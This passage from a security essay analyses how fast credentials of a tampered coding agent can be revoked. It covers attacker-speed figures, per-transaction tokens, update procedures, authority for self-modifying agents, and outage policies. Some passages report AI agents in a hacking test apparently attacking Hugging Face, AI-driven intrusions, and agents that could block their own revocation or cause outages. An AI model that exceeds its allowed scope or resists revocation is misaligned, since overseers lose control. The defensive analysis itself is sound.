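### What the attacker gains

An attacker may gain less than the agent's full privileges. If the agent's keys are in separate hardware, the replacement test runner can't copy them and has to get the model to make harmful calls. The argument still holds, because an attacker with less access does harm more slowly or not at all.

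Slow revocation is a bigger problem if the attacker can use the first credentials to gain more access. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) describe an intrusion that their company, the security vendor Sysdig, observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder began with stolen test credentials that gave limited rights in an organisation's AWS account, and had administrator rights eight minutes later. The intruder eventually acted through 19 different identities, so by the end, revoking the stolen credentials would have achieved very little. Brucato and Clark suspect that language models carried out much of the intrusion, partly because the intruder tried account numbers that looked invented.

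The argument doesn't cover attackers who get the agent's privileges without modifying its harness, for example through a stolen key or a prompt injection, because no measurement then triggers a revocation.

### How fast attackers move

The published figures below give only a rough idea of E, because none of them is timed from a change to an agent's harness. Most come from companies that sell protection against fast attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's initial access and their move to another system. ReliaQuest measures the same period among its customers, and the time to data theft; its results appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Google's security firm Mandiant measures how long one criminal group takes to pass its access to another.

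Two tests used working AWS keys as bait. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) left keys on a server that resembled AI infrastructure and measured the time between each key being read and being used. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) put 75 keys in code repositories, made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours, and logged every use.

Some individual attacks by AI agents have also been timed. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes an attack that Microsoft reported in November 2026, and the Russian-language round-up *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026) describes one that Amazon recorded on a decoy system.

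| Interval | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access to another system, 2025 | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike (vendor) |
| Initial access to another system, 2025 | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes | ReliaQuest (vendor) |
| Initial access to data theft, 2025 | Fastest 6 minutes | ReliaQuest (vendor) |
| Initial access to a second criminal group, 2025 | Median 22 seconds | Mandiant (vendor) |
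| Reading a bait key to using it, May 2026 | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh | CyberDesserts |
| Publishing a repository to the first use of its key, June 2026 | Earliest 6 minutes | Codatus |
| Stolen credentials to administrator rights | 8 minutes, one case | Sysdig (vendor) |
| Searching for exposed credentials to extracting cloud secrets | 5 minutes, one case | Microsoft (vendor) |
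| Complete attack on a decoy system | 12 minutes 42 seconds, one case | Amazon (vendor) |

Averages can't support the claim that harm takes at least E, because a single attack faster than the window disproves it. The 100-second bound is the company's worst case, so it should be compared with the attacker's best case. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike reported needed 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions another intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes. The fastest cases also vary widely between vendors. The fastest thefts Palo Alto Networks investigated took 72 minutes, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, while ReliaQuest's fastest took six.

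Breakout time can also differ from time to harm, because an intruder can steal data from the first machine without ever reaching a second, or reach a second and wait for months. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers. A short window would deny a patient spy most of that access, provided the company detected the change.

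The bait tests come closer to the question, but their results differ because they start timing at different points. Codatus's times include how long it took someone to discover that a repository had become public. The test's author, who posts as peternovakdev, expected 60 seconds of exposure to be enough but found that most first uses came after about eight minutes. CyberDesserts started timing after an intruder had read the key. In one case, a different machine running different software used the key 28 to 48 seconds after it was read, which leaves little time for a person to be involved.

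An intruder's first use of a key doesn't necessarily cause harm. In another CyberDesserts case, the intruder used the key after 74 seconds and then spent six minutes testing whether it gave access to storage, email and notifications. An attacker who already knew what the key could do would not have needed to spend those six minutes testing it.

### From seconds to actions

Deochake's five agents made 3.9 calls a second. At that rate, 100 seconds is enough for about 390 calls, or about 270 if the last 30 seconds only allow accepted actions to finish. Other measured rates give very different totals.

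| Activity | Calls or commands a second | In 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's decoy: 94 events in 12 minutes 42 seconds | 0.12 | 12 |
| CrowdStrike's estimate for AI agents: 1,500 commands an hour | 0.42 | 42 |
| Deochake's five agents | 3.9 | 390 |
| Misuse of stolen AI access: nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | About 1,670 | About 167,000 |

The last rate comes from a campaign in CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), in which intruders ran up large bills on other people's AI services. They only had to repeat the same kind of request, which is faster than exploring an unfamiliar system. In attacks on Argentine medical organisations that CrowdStrike investigated, an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after its first attempt failed, then took another 17 minutes to obtain five password hashes. A 100-second window would have ended well before the agent obtained them.

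Fast attacks can also be easier to notice. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that attacks by AI agents can leave telltale bursts of activity. An altered coding agent that makes 270 calls in 70 seconds might well trigger an alarm, but one that makes a single call probably won't.

### One call can be enough

A single call can copy a secret, send a payment or create a new credential. The attacker also chooses when to begin. Before touching the harness, they can study the company's systems, write a replacement test runner and try it on a copy of their own. They can then wait until the agent has a new token, install the replacement and have it act the first time it runs.

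E is measured from the modification, so it excludes this preparation. Preparation can make later steps much faster. Mandiant reports that the median time before one criminal group passed its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025, because the first group increasingly installed the second group's tools during the initial break-in.

For a well-prepared attacker, E may therefore be no longer than one call, which takes about a quarter of a second at 3.9 calls a second. If hashing the harness takes a second, even continuous measurement is too slow. Privileges therefore cannot always be removed before an attacker acts.

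A company can still remove privileges before an attacker completes particular actions by imposing a minimum E. In the running example, every service refuses the coding agent within 70 seconds of the change. The deployment service could hold each deployment for more than 70 seconds and check the agent's status again before starting it. A deployment requested one second after noon would still be waiting when the revocation arrived, and the service would cancel it. This works only if a measurement detects the change. It also works poorly for reading data, because few agents could do their jobs if every read took more than a minute.

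### What revocation stops

Revocation can stop some attacks already under way. In one case reported by Google and Mandiant, intruders using leaked credentials made millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours, until someone revoked the credentials. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that fraudulent charges in similar cases sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day.

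Revocation had a more mixed result in the Sysdig intrusion. The victim withdrew access before the intruder deployed a method it had prepared for generating more credentials. But by then the intruder had created a new administrator account and new keys for four existing users. Revoking the stolen test credentials wouldn't have disabled any of these. One of the intruder's scripts was also designed to start a server that outsiders could reach without AWS credentials.

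An attacker may be able to undo a revocation while it is spreading. Agavriloae, who measured the four-second delay at AWS, later created a tool called notyet that uses the delay to keep access. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes how the tool starts with a working credential, obtains administrator rights and then tries to keep them whatever the defenders do. The security firm OFFENSAI released it so that incident-response teams can test their procedures. The tool also shows that the 100-second bound depends on the agent being unable to interfere with its own revocation. The company should therefore issue revocations from an account or system that the agent can't change.

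Slower revocation gives the attacker more chances. Leon found that deleted Google API keys could keep working for nearly 23 minutes, long enough for any of the individual attacks in the table above.

Still, revoking late is better than not revoking. In the CyberDesserts test, stolen keys reached machines that had never contacted the bait server, and some of those machines were still using a key at least 17 hours after the researchers took the server down. Revoking the key would have stopped everyone who had a copy from using it, though the company has no such remedy for copied customer data.

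### Probability and expected damage

A weaker claim is easier to defend: a shorter window makes it less likely that harm comes before revocation. Let T be the time from the modification to the first serious harm, and W the length of the exposure window. Then:

P(harm before revocation) = P(T ≤ W)

If first use counts as the harm, the seven CyberDesserts cases roughly illustrate why the benefit of a shorter window depends on how fast attackers are. Two intruders used their key within 60 seconds, five within 100 seconds and six within 395 seconds. Shortening the window from 395 seconds to 100 would have prevented one first use, and shortening it from 100 to 60 would have prevented three more. The sample is tiny and involves stolen keys rather than modified harnesses.

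The next table illustrates the same point with a simple model in which harm that hasn't yet begun is equally likely to begin at any moment. If the average time to harm is τ, the probability that harm begins within time W is 1 − e^(−W/τ).

| Average time to first harm | 395-second window | 100-second window | 10-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 20% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 90 seconds | 99% | 67% | 11% |
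| 1 second | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The model assumes that attackers don't change their behaviour when the company shortens the window, so it isn't a forecast. The assumption is reasonable for criminals who run the same tools against thousands of targets. An attacker who has chosen this particular coding agent is more likely to adapt, and would move towards the bottom row.

Expected damage also depends on what happens after the first harm. If the first harmful action costs K and further misuse costs *r* per second, then:

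expected damage = K × P(T ≤ W) + *r* × (average time between first harm and revocation)

Suppose an attacker immediately starts running up AI charges at $100,000 a day, or about $1.16 a second. A one-hour token would allow about $4,170 in charges, a 395-second window $457 and a 100-second window $116, so the loss falls almost in proportion to the window. If the attacker instead copies a signing key with the first call, the company loses K whether the window lasts an hour or ten seconds.

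| Claim | Harms it covers | Harms it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| A short window prevents harm | Actions that a service holds until it has rechecked the agent | Anything the agent can do at once |
| A short window makes harm less likely | Attacks that need time to explore, or that wait in a queue | Attacks prepared in advance |
| A short window reduces expected damage | Harm that builds up, such as AI charges, bulk copying and mass emails | The first secret copied, payment sent or credential created |

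A spending or volume limit reduces the damage however quickly the attacker works. If the coding agent can read only 100 customer records a day, a modified version can't copy 10,000 of them in 70 seconds.

### A new measurement before each irreversible action

The company can require proof before an irreversible action instead of trying to remove the agent's privileges afterwards. When the coding agent requests a deployment, the deployment service can use the background-check model and require a measurement taken after the request. If an attacker has replaced the test runner and the replacement is still in place, the first deployment request fails no matter how quickly it arrives. Jiang and Wang want this check available before any high-impact operation.

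This check is needed for more than payments and deployments. Reading a secret and emailing a file to an outsider are also irreversible, and creating a credential can be reversed only if somebody finds it. Eurasia Review argues for enforcing access decisions where the data is, so that a service can refuse an unauthorised request before anyone has identified an attack. In the Microsoft case, a security team that took five minutes to respond to an alert could have been too late to stop the agent from extracting the secrets.

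If the check produces a general-purpose token, the agent can pass the check for a harmless request and then use the token for a harmful one. Limiting each token to one transaction prevents this, though an attacker who restores the original files before the measurement may still pass the check.

### Authority for one transaction: SPT-Txn

*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) specifies tokens of this kind. It is an experimental Internet-Draft by one person, was submitted in July 2026, and expires on 20 January 2027. Its premise is that a compromised agent with an ordinary role always has all of that role's authority. Under SPT-Txn, the agent must declare each action and gets a token that authorises only that action, for a few seconds.

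For the coding agent, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The agent's software proves its identity to an issuer with a signed credential, such as a SPIFFE token. The issuer returns a root token that sets the most the agent may do.
2. If the agent delegates work, each sub-agent gets a narrower token that can't outlive the one above it.
3. Before deploying, the agent declares its intent, which consists of a tool, its parameters and a target. Here these might be "deploy", "build 4127" and "live service". A transaction token records a hash of the declaration.
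4. The deployment service computes the same hash from the call it actually receives. It refuses the call if the hashes differ, and also checks the signatures, expiry times, permissions and the agent's possession of the right private key.
5. The service signs a receipt for its decision, including a refusal. The receipt distinguishes a failed check from an outage.

The hash in the third step is:

intent digest = SHA-256(version label, zero byte, canonical form of the declaration)

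Coetzee ranks a mismatch between the issuer's canonical form and the service's as the most likely serious risk, because it could let an agent bypass authorisation entirely. The draft therefore forbids ambiguous input, such as duplicate field names or decimal numbers, instead of normalising it. Services must also record used tokens so that nobody can reuse them.

A thief who copied the token for build 4127 couldn't use it to deploy build 4128 or read the customer database. But the token's short life doesn't by itself guarantee a short exposure window. The draft requires every token to expire no later than the attestation it relies on, and that attestation may be several minutes old. If the agent attested at 11:59 with a five-minute credential and was then altered, it could keep getting new transaction tokens until 12:04.

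An optional rule fixes this. An issuer may require, for certain actions, an attestation newer than a given number of seconds. With evidence at most two seconds old, a five-second token and a five-second clock error, the last action would have to start within:

A + L + s = 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 seconds

of the modification. An action that takes 30 seconds could then finish up to 42 seconds after it. If the agent never holds more than one unused token, it could start at most about nine calls at Deochake's rate (3.9 × 2 + 1), compared with 270 in the running example. But even nine calls are enough to copy a secret. To stop the first one, the measurement has to follow the request.

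SPT-Txn can use the Token Status List for revocation, so the revocation delay depends on how often a service downloads the list. The service must not fetch a new list while deciding on a call, and it must refuse the call if its stored list is missing or has expired.

The attestation in the draft also covers less than a harness digest does. Its examples are credentials from SPIFFE, Kubernetes (a system for running containers) and cloud providers. These credentials wouldn't normally show that a test runner had been replaced. The company would have to make the issuer check the harness digest too.

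Even then, the agent might truthfully declare a harmful action, such as deploying a build that already contains a back door, and every hash would match. Coetzee acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against an agent that does something harmful it is authorised to do.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, apply a similar idea to payments. All five are executives at ChainIT, whose product they describe. Their system issues a credential for one exact payment and uses it up when the payment goes through. It also sets money aside from the agent's budget beforehand, so two simultaneous requests can't spend the same money. Low-risk payments can rely on a stored status, while high-risk ones may require a live check. The agent never has unrestricted access to the payment account, and a person must approve the exact details of any payment outside its limits. An altered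 agent could still waste money within those limits, but the company using it would know the maximum loss in advance.

### When detection takes longest

These calculations all assume that the company learns of the modification quickly. In the running example, measurement and the decision to revoke take at most 62 seconds. Relying on activity logs would be slower, since according to CyberDesserts, AWS typically delivers its records five to 15 minutes after a call.

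People respond even more slowly. In September 2026, intruders used two previously unknown flaws to enter a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, and AI agents then carried out the rest of the attack. The institute's team took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more hours to contain it, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. ReliaQuest claims that its customers contain an attack in four minutes on average with automation, compared with 16 hours without it. ReliaQuest sells the automation, but the Dutch case suggests its 16-hour figure is plausible.

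The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, went unattributed for longer. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Only on 20 July did OpenAI conclude that its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability, had probably carried it out. That seven-day delay was about 6,000 times as long as the coding agent's 100-second window. According to SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, the first signals came from Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection, and the attack involved more than 17,000 actions, most of them unsuccessful.

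A harness digest might not have helped stop the attack. Werner, in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, notes that OpenAI had deliberately loosened the agents' usual safeguards for the test. If OpenAI had approved a digest of that set-up, the agents' harness could have matched it throughout the attack, and they could have kept renewing their tokens. The agents also used credentials stolen from Hugging Face, which OpenAI could not revoke.

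## Legitimate updates, false alarms and outages

Most changes to a harness are routine maintenance. Developers correct prompts, add tools and install security fixes, and each update alters the digest just as a back door would. If a company runs 10,000 coding agents and releases a new harness every week, its agents go through about 520,000 legitimate digest changes a year. Revoking an agent's access after every change would stop the whole fleet once a week.

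Letting changes through unchecked brings back the original problem, in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, a digital-identity group, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The company therefore has to give its verifier the new reference value before the change reaches any agent.

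### A safe update

Suppose the company wants to move its agents from version 41 of the harness to version 42. A safe order is:

1. A build machine that the agents can't write to assembles version 42 and computes its digest. Someone other than the author of the change reviews it, then signs the digest and version number together.
2. The company adds the new value to every verifier's list, keeps the old one, and waits for each verifier to confirm. An agent that updated too early would fail its next measurement.
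3. The company updates a few agents, watches them, and then updates the rest. Each agent finishes or pauses its task and restarts, because a running process can keep the old code in memory. It then needs a new measurement to get a token.
4. At a fixed deadline, the verifiers stop accepting version 41.
5. The verifiers raise their minimum version to 42 and never lower it.

An agent that renewed its token just before the deadline can keep working on version 41 for up to L + s + F = 300 + 5 + 30 = 335 seconds, unless the company also revokes the token.

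Between steps 2 and 4, the verifier accepts both version 41 and version 42, so an attacker can choose either. This matters most if version 42 fixes a security flaw. If the overlap lasts 24 hours, the attacker could reinstall version 41 on an updated agent and exploit the flaw for up to that long while every measurement matched an approved value. The verifier can prevent this by rejecting version 41 from any agent that has already reported version 42. An attacker might still block an agent's update to keep it on version 41, so the deadline is still needed.

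The verifier should also compare the digest of the whole harness with those of approved versions. If it checked each file against a list of approved files, an attacker could mix old and new files. An update that changes ten files would allow 1,024 combinations, of which the company has reviewed only two.

How long the overlap should last depends on the reason for the update. A week may do no harm if the update rewords a prompt. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in version 41, the company may have to withdraw that version at once and leave agents still running it without access until they update.

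### Preventing a return to the old version

The signature on version 41's approval stays valid after the company withdraws the approval. An attacker who could send a verifier last month's signed list might get the old version accepted again. Each list therefore needs a sequence number, and verifiers should refuse any list with a lower number than the last one they accepted. Restoring a verifier from an old backup could undo this protection, so the company should store the sequence number and minimum version where a restore won't overwrite them.

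Sometimes the company wants to return to version 41, for example because version 42 keeps crashing. It can release the old files as version 43, with a new review and any security fix added. One of the hashed files has to contain the version number. Without it, if nothing else has changed, version 43 has the same digest as version 41, and approving it also approves every old copy of version 41.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

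This procedure suits releases that people write and review. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) describes agents as "self-updating" and argues that traditional identity management, which assumes long-lived human accounts, doesn't fit them. A coding agent with permission to rewrite its own test runner might produce several versions an hour, and its digest would stop matching after the first edit. Leaving the test runner out of the digest would hide an attacker's edits as well as the agent's own.

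Software could test and approve each new version automatically, but the company would then have to decide how much authority that version gets. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why copying the old permissions is unsafe. In its example, an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and occupy one production slot. It creates two new versions of itself, and both pass review. If each inherits the original grant, together they can spend 200 units and occupy two slots. If one can read sensitive data and the other can send data outside, they may also be able to leak something that neither could leak alone.

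Zhu and Wang treat every new version as a separate "generation". Each generation's identifier is a hash that covers its code and configuration, its parent, the source of its authority and a sequence number that never repeats. Two generations with identical files therefore have different identifiers, even though their harness digests would be the same. A ledger outside the agents' control records what each generation may do and how much it has spent. A broker checks the ledger before every guarded action.

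When an agent replaces itself, the ledger retires the old generation and activates the new one in a single transaction. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both active. A company could combine this with a fleet-wide overlap in which some agents run version 41 and others run version 42, but no agent holds authority under both.

When an agent splits into copies, the ledger retires the original and divides what remains of its authority:

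sum of the copies' budgets ≤ original budget − amount already spent

If the original has spent 30 of its 100 units, two copies might receive 40 and 30. A permission that only one agent may hold can go to only one copy.

A rollback also creates a new generation. Suppose the copy with 40 units spends 10 and then returns to the original agent's files. The restored version can receive at most 30 units, even though the original once had 100. It also needs a new approval from someone who isn't under the same control as whoever proposed the change.

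Each generation's record lists all its ancestors. If the company revokes an ancestor, the broker refuses every descendant at its next guarded action, even if the descendant was offline during the revocation, so the company doesn't have to find the running processes. To continue the work, the company must issue a new grant from an independent source once no generation in the old population is active.

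Zhu and Wang tested 32 prepared decisions on two implementations, and all 64 results matched the expected answers, with 28 actions allowed and 36 refused. A separate checker accepted the original records and rejected all 28 altered ones. The design also passed 16 tests in which a crash interrupted it and 32 in which operations competed. Zhu and Wang then applied it to one modified agent from each of two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine (a research system in which coding agents rewrite their own code). In both cases, the new version took over and the broker refused the old one.

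These tests check the accounting on cases that Zhu and Wang chose. Their prototype doesn't verify signatures or authenticate its callers, so a real deployment would have to add both. The design also doesn't judge whether a modification is good. If a prompt injection causes the coding agent to weaken its own test runner, and the reviewer misses it, the harmful version becomes a properly registered generation.

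### False alarms

A company that measures 10,000 agents every minute makes 10,000 × 1,440 = 14.4 million checks a day. If one check in a million reports a mismatch when nothing unapproved has changed, the company wrongly revokes about 14 agents a day, in addition to any that lose access because of missed heartbeats. These false mismatches happen when a program reads a file halfway through an update, a disk is failing, or a verifier is using an outdated list of approved hashes, not because of errors in SHA-256 itself.

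For a single agent, this means one wrongful revocation every 694 days. But real attacks may be far rarer. If attackers alter one agent in the fleet each year, the company gets about 5,256 false alarms for every real one. Investigating them at half an hour each takes about seven hours a day, and the staff who do it will soon expect every alarm to be false.

Measuring more often shortens the exposure window but produces more false alarms. The table uses an assumed error rate of one in a million for every check.

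| Measurement interval | Checks a day | Wrongful revocations a day | Bound by revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.88 million | 2.9 | 340 seconds |
| 1 minute | 14.4 million | 14.4 | 100 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 86.4 million | 86.4 | 50 seconds |

The easiest remedy is to measure again before revoking. If errors were independent, two in a row would cause a wrongful revocation about once in 190 years. But some errors persist, because a damaged file gives the same wrong digest twice. If one in ten persists, the company still wrongly revokes about 1.4 agents a day, though the machines running them need repair anyway.

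A second measurement might add two seconds to the decision time, raising the 100-second bound to 102. It also gives an attacker a chance to restore the original file. The company should therefore hold the agent's riskier actions during the retry, and clear the agent only if an append-only log shows that it hasn't loaded any unapproved code.

### A wrong reference value

Random errors affect agents one at a time, but a single publishing mistake can affect them all. If someone mistakenly publishes the digest of a test build as version 42 and withdraws version 41, every agent fails its next measurement, and within 70 seconds all the services refuse all 10,000 agents. Random errors would take 694 days to cause that many wrongful revocations.

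The company can limit the damage by having its software pause revocation and call a person when mismatches surge. At 14.4 false mismatches a day, it should expect an average of one every 100 minutes, so 100 in a single minute are almost certainly not random. But an attacker who tampers with a package that all the agents use would also cause thousands of mismatches at once, and the pause would let those agents keep their access.

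The digests can help separate the two cases. If every failing agent reports version 41, which was acceptable until a minute ago, somebody has probably published the wrong list. If they all report a digest that nobody recognises, a compromised package is more likely and the revocations should continue. The company can avoid most publishing mistakes by trying each new list on one verifier and a few agents first.

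### Attackers who want the agent revoked

An attacker who only wants to stop a service doesn't need a working back door, because changing one character in a hashed file may be enough to make the company's own software cut off the agent. Covering more files in the digest makes changes harder to hide but gives this attacker more files to choose from. In Zhu and Wang's design, an attacker who got an ancestor revoked would also stop all its descendants.

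Automatic repair may not restore the service. Suppose a clean reinstallation takes five minutes, and the attacker changes the file again as soon as it finishes. The agent then has access for at most 70 seconds in every 370, or 19% of the time.

The company can reduce the risk by restricting who can write to the harness, checking who sends each revocation request, and running agents on machines that don't share an administrator account. For the coding agent, losing access is still the better outcome, because an attacker who can edit the harness could have installed a back door instead. But if an agent dispatches ambulances, its operator should have people or simpler software ready to take over, so that revoking the agent doesn't stop the service.

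### When nobody can check

During a verifier outage, a service may be unable to verify an agent even though it has no reason to suspect it. If agents have stored tokens, a short outage may go unnoticed. When agents renew 300-second tokens only at expiry, a two-minute outage interrupts 40% of them, compared with 3.3% for one-hour tokens. If they renew the 300-second tokens halfway through, the outage interrupts none of them, because every agent has at least 150 seconds left when it begins.

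In a longer outage, the services have to fail closed and refuse the agents, or fail open and accept them without current proof.

The main argument for failing closed is that an attacker can cause an outage to keep an altered agent's access. Zhu and Wang's design follows this reasoning and never treats missing information as permission when a timeout expires.

The argument for failing open is that most outages aren't attacks, and stopping agents can do harm. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, a 2026 proposal by He and Yu, uses the example of an operations agent that repairs a failing service by changing network rules, adding servers and replacing database passwords. If the same fault has taken down the verifier, failing closed prevents the agent from making the repair that would restore the verifier.

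A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *c* be the cost per hour of stopped agents, *t* the length of the outage in hours, *q* the probability that an attacker can use an altered agent during it, and H the harm that would follow. Failing open costs less on average if:

*q* × H < *c* × *t*

If stopped agents cost $2,000 an hour and an attack would cost $1 million, failing open for an hour is cheaper only if *q*, the chance of an attack during that hour, is below 0.2%. It may be that low in an accidental outage, but it is close to 100% if an attacker caused the outage in order to use an altered agent. The service usually can't distinguish between the two.

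### Sorting actions by consequence

A company doesn't have to make the same choice for every action. In He and Yu's design, the agent has no credentials of its own and can only propose actions. Software outside the agent turns each proposal into an exact description, and gives it a score:

consequence = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is how much of the system the action affects, P is the extra privileges it needs, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is how hard the action is to reverse, and U is the uncertainty of the evidence. The company sets the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements. When the classification is in doubt, He and Yu advise erring towards a higher one.

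The score helps determine the action's level and the approvals it needs. An approved action gets a signed certificate, and a broker checks the certificate again just before carrying out the action. The certificate contains a revocation epoch, a number that the company increases to invalidate older certificates. If the epoch has increased since approval, the broker refuses. If the whole fleet shared one epoch, revoking one agent over a false alarm would invalidate every other agent's certificates too.

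The broker refuses an action at any level if the signature is wrong, the certificate has expired, or the action doesn't match the one approved. He and Yu specify failing closed at the two highest levels, L3 and L4, for checks on whether the revocation epoch is current and whether the target system has changed since approval. Since the broker refuses a known old epoch at any level, the difference between levels presumably matters when it can't get the information. If so, an outage would block only high-consequence actions, such as opening a server's remote-login port to the whole internet, which the proposal places at L4.

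Blackburn and colleagues, whose payment system requires live checks only for riskier transactions, also separate "Stale/Unknown" from "Reject" as an outcome. The distinction is useful for agents too, because a service can retry when it lacks information but should refuse when it knows that the harness doesn't match. The coding agent's rules might look like this:

| Action | Status unknown | Known mismatch |
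|---|---|---|
| Run tests in an isolated environment | Allow for ten minutes | Refuse |
| Write to a separate branch | Allow for ten minutes, then review the changes | Refuse |
| Merge into the main branch | Wait for the verifier | Refuse |
| Read customer data | Refuse | Refuse |
| Deploy to the live service | Refuse unless a person approves the exact build | Refuse |

The ten minutes, counted from the token's expiry, raise the bound for the two permitted actions to 995 seconds, as a ten-minute cache would.

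Sorting is only as reliable as the scores. He and Yu acknowledge that steps that look acceptable individually, such as opening a firewall, expanding a role and exporting logs, can add up to a serious failure. An altered agent could take many small steps during an outage, so the company should limit their number as well. There is also little evidence about how the design performs. He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 sample actions in 2,500 attempts and describe their measurements as preliminary.

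### NIST's advice in 2026

In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It received more than 600 responses, which shaped the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October.

Besides limiting agents' access, the tenets call for more human involvement as the stakes rise. According to Biometric Update, organisations should apply them based on the risk of an agent's transactions, its operating environment, and the data and tools it can use. That supports sorting by consequence, though Biometric Update's account gives no rule for when a verifier is unreachable. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

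Asking a person to approve everything during an outage isn't a solution either. In an August post, NIST listed overusing human approvals among the poor practices that agent projects risk reviving, along with static tokens and overly broad access. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST also warned of fatigue among people who approve agents' actions. A company that requires approval only for deployments can expect more careful decisions than one that asks about every test run.

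NIST's advice is stricter for incidents involving highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test such agents with little supervision. "Super Intelligence" is the name that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The guidance calls for organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies also call for ways to block or terminate agents rapidly, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Such an agent could exploit a rule that accepts every agent when the verifier is down, and it might learn to cause the outage itself.
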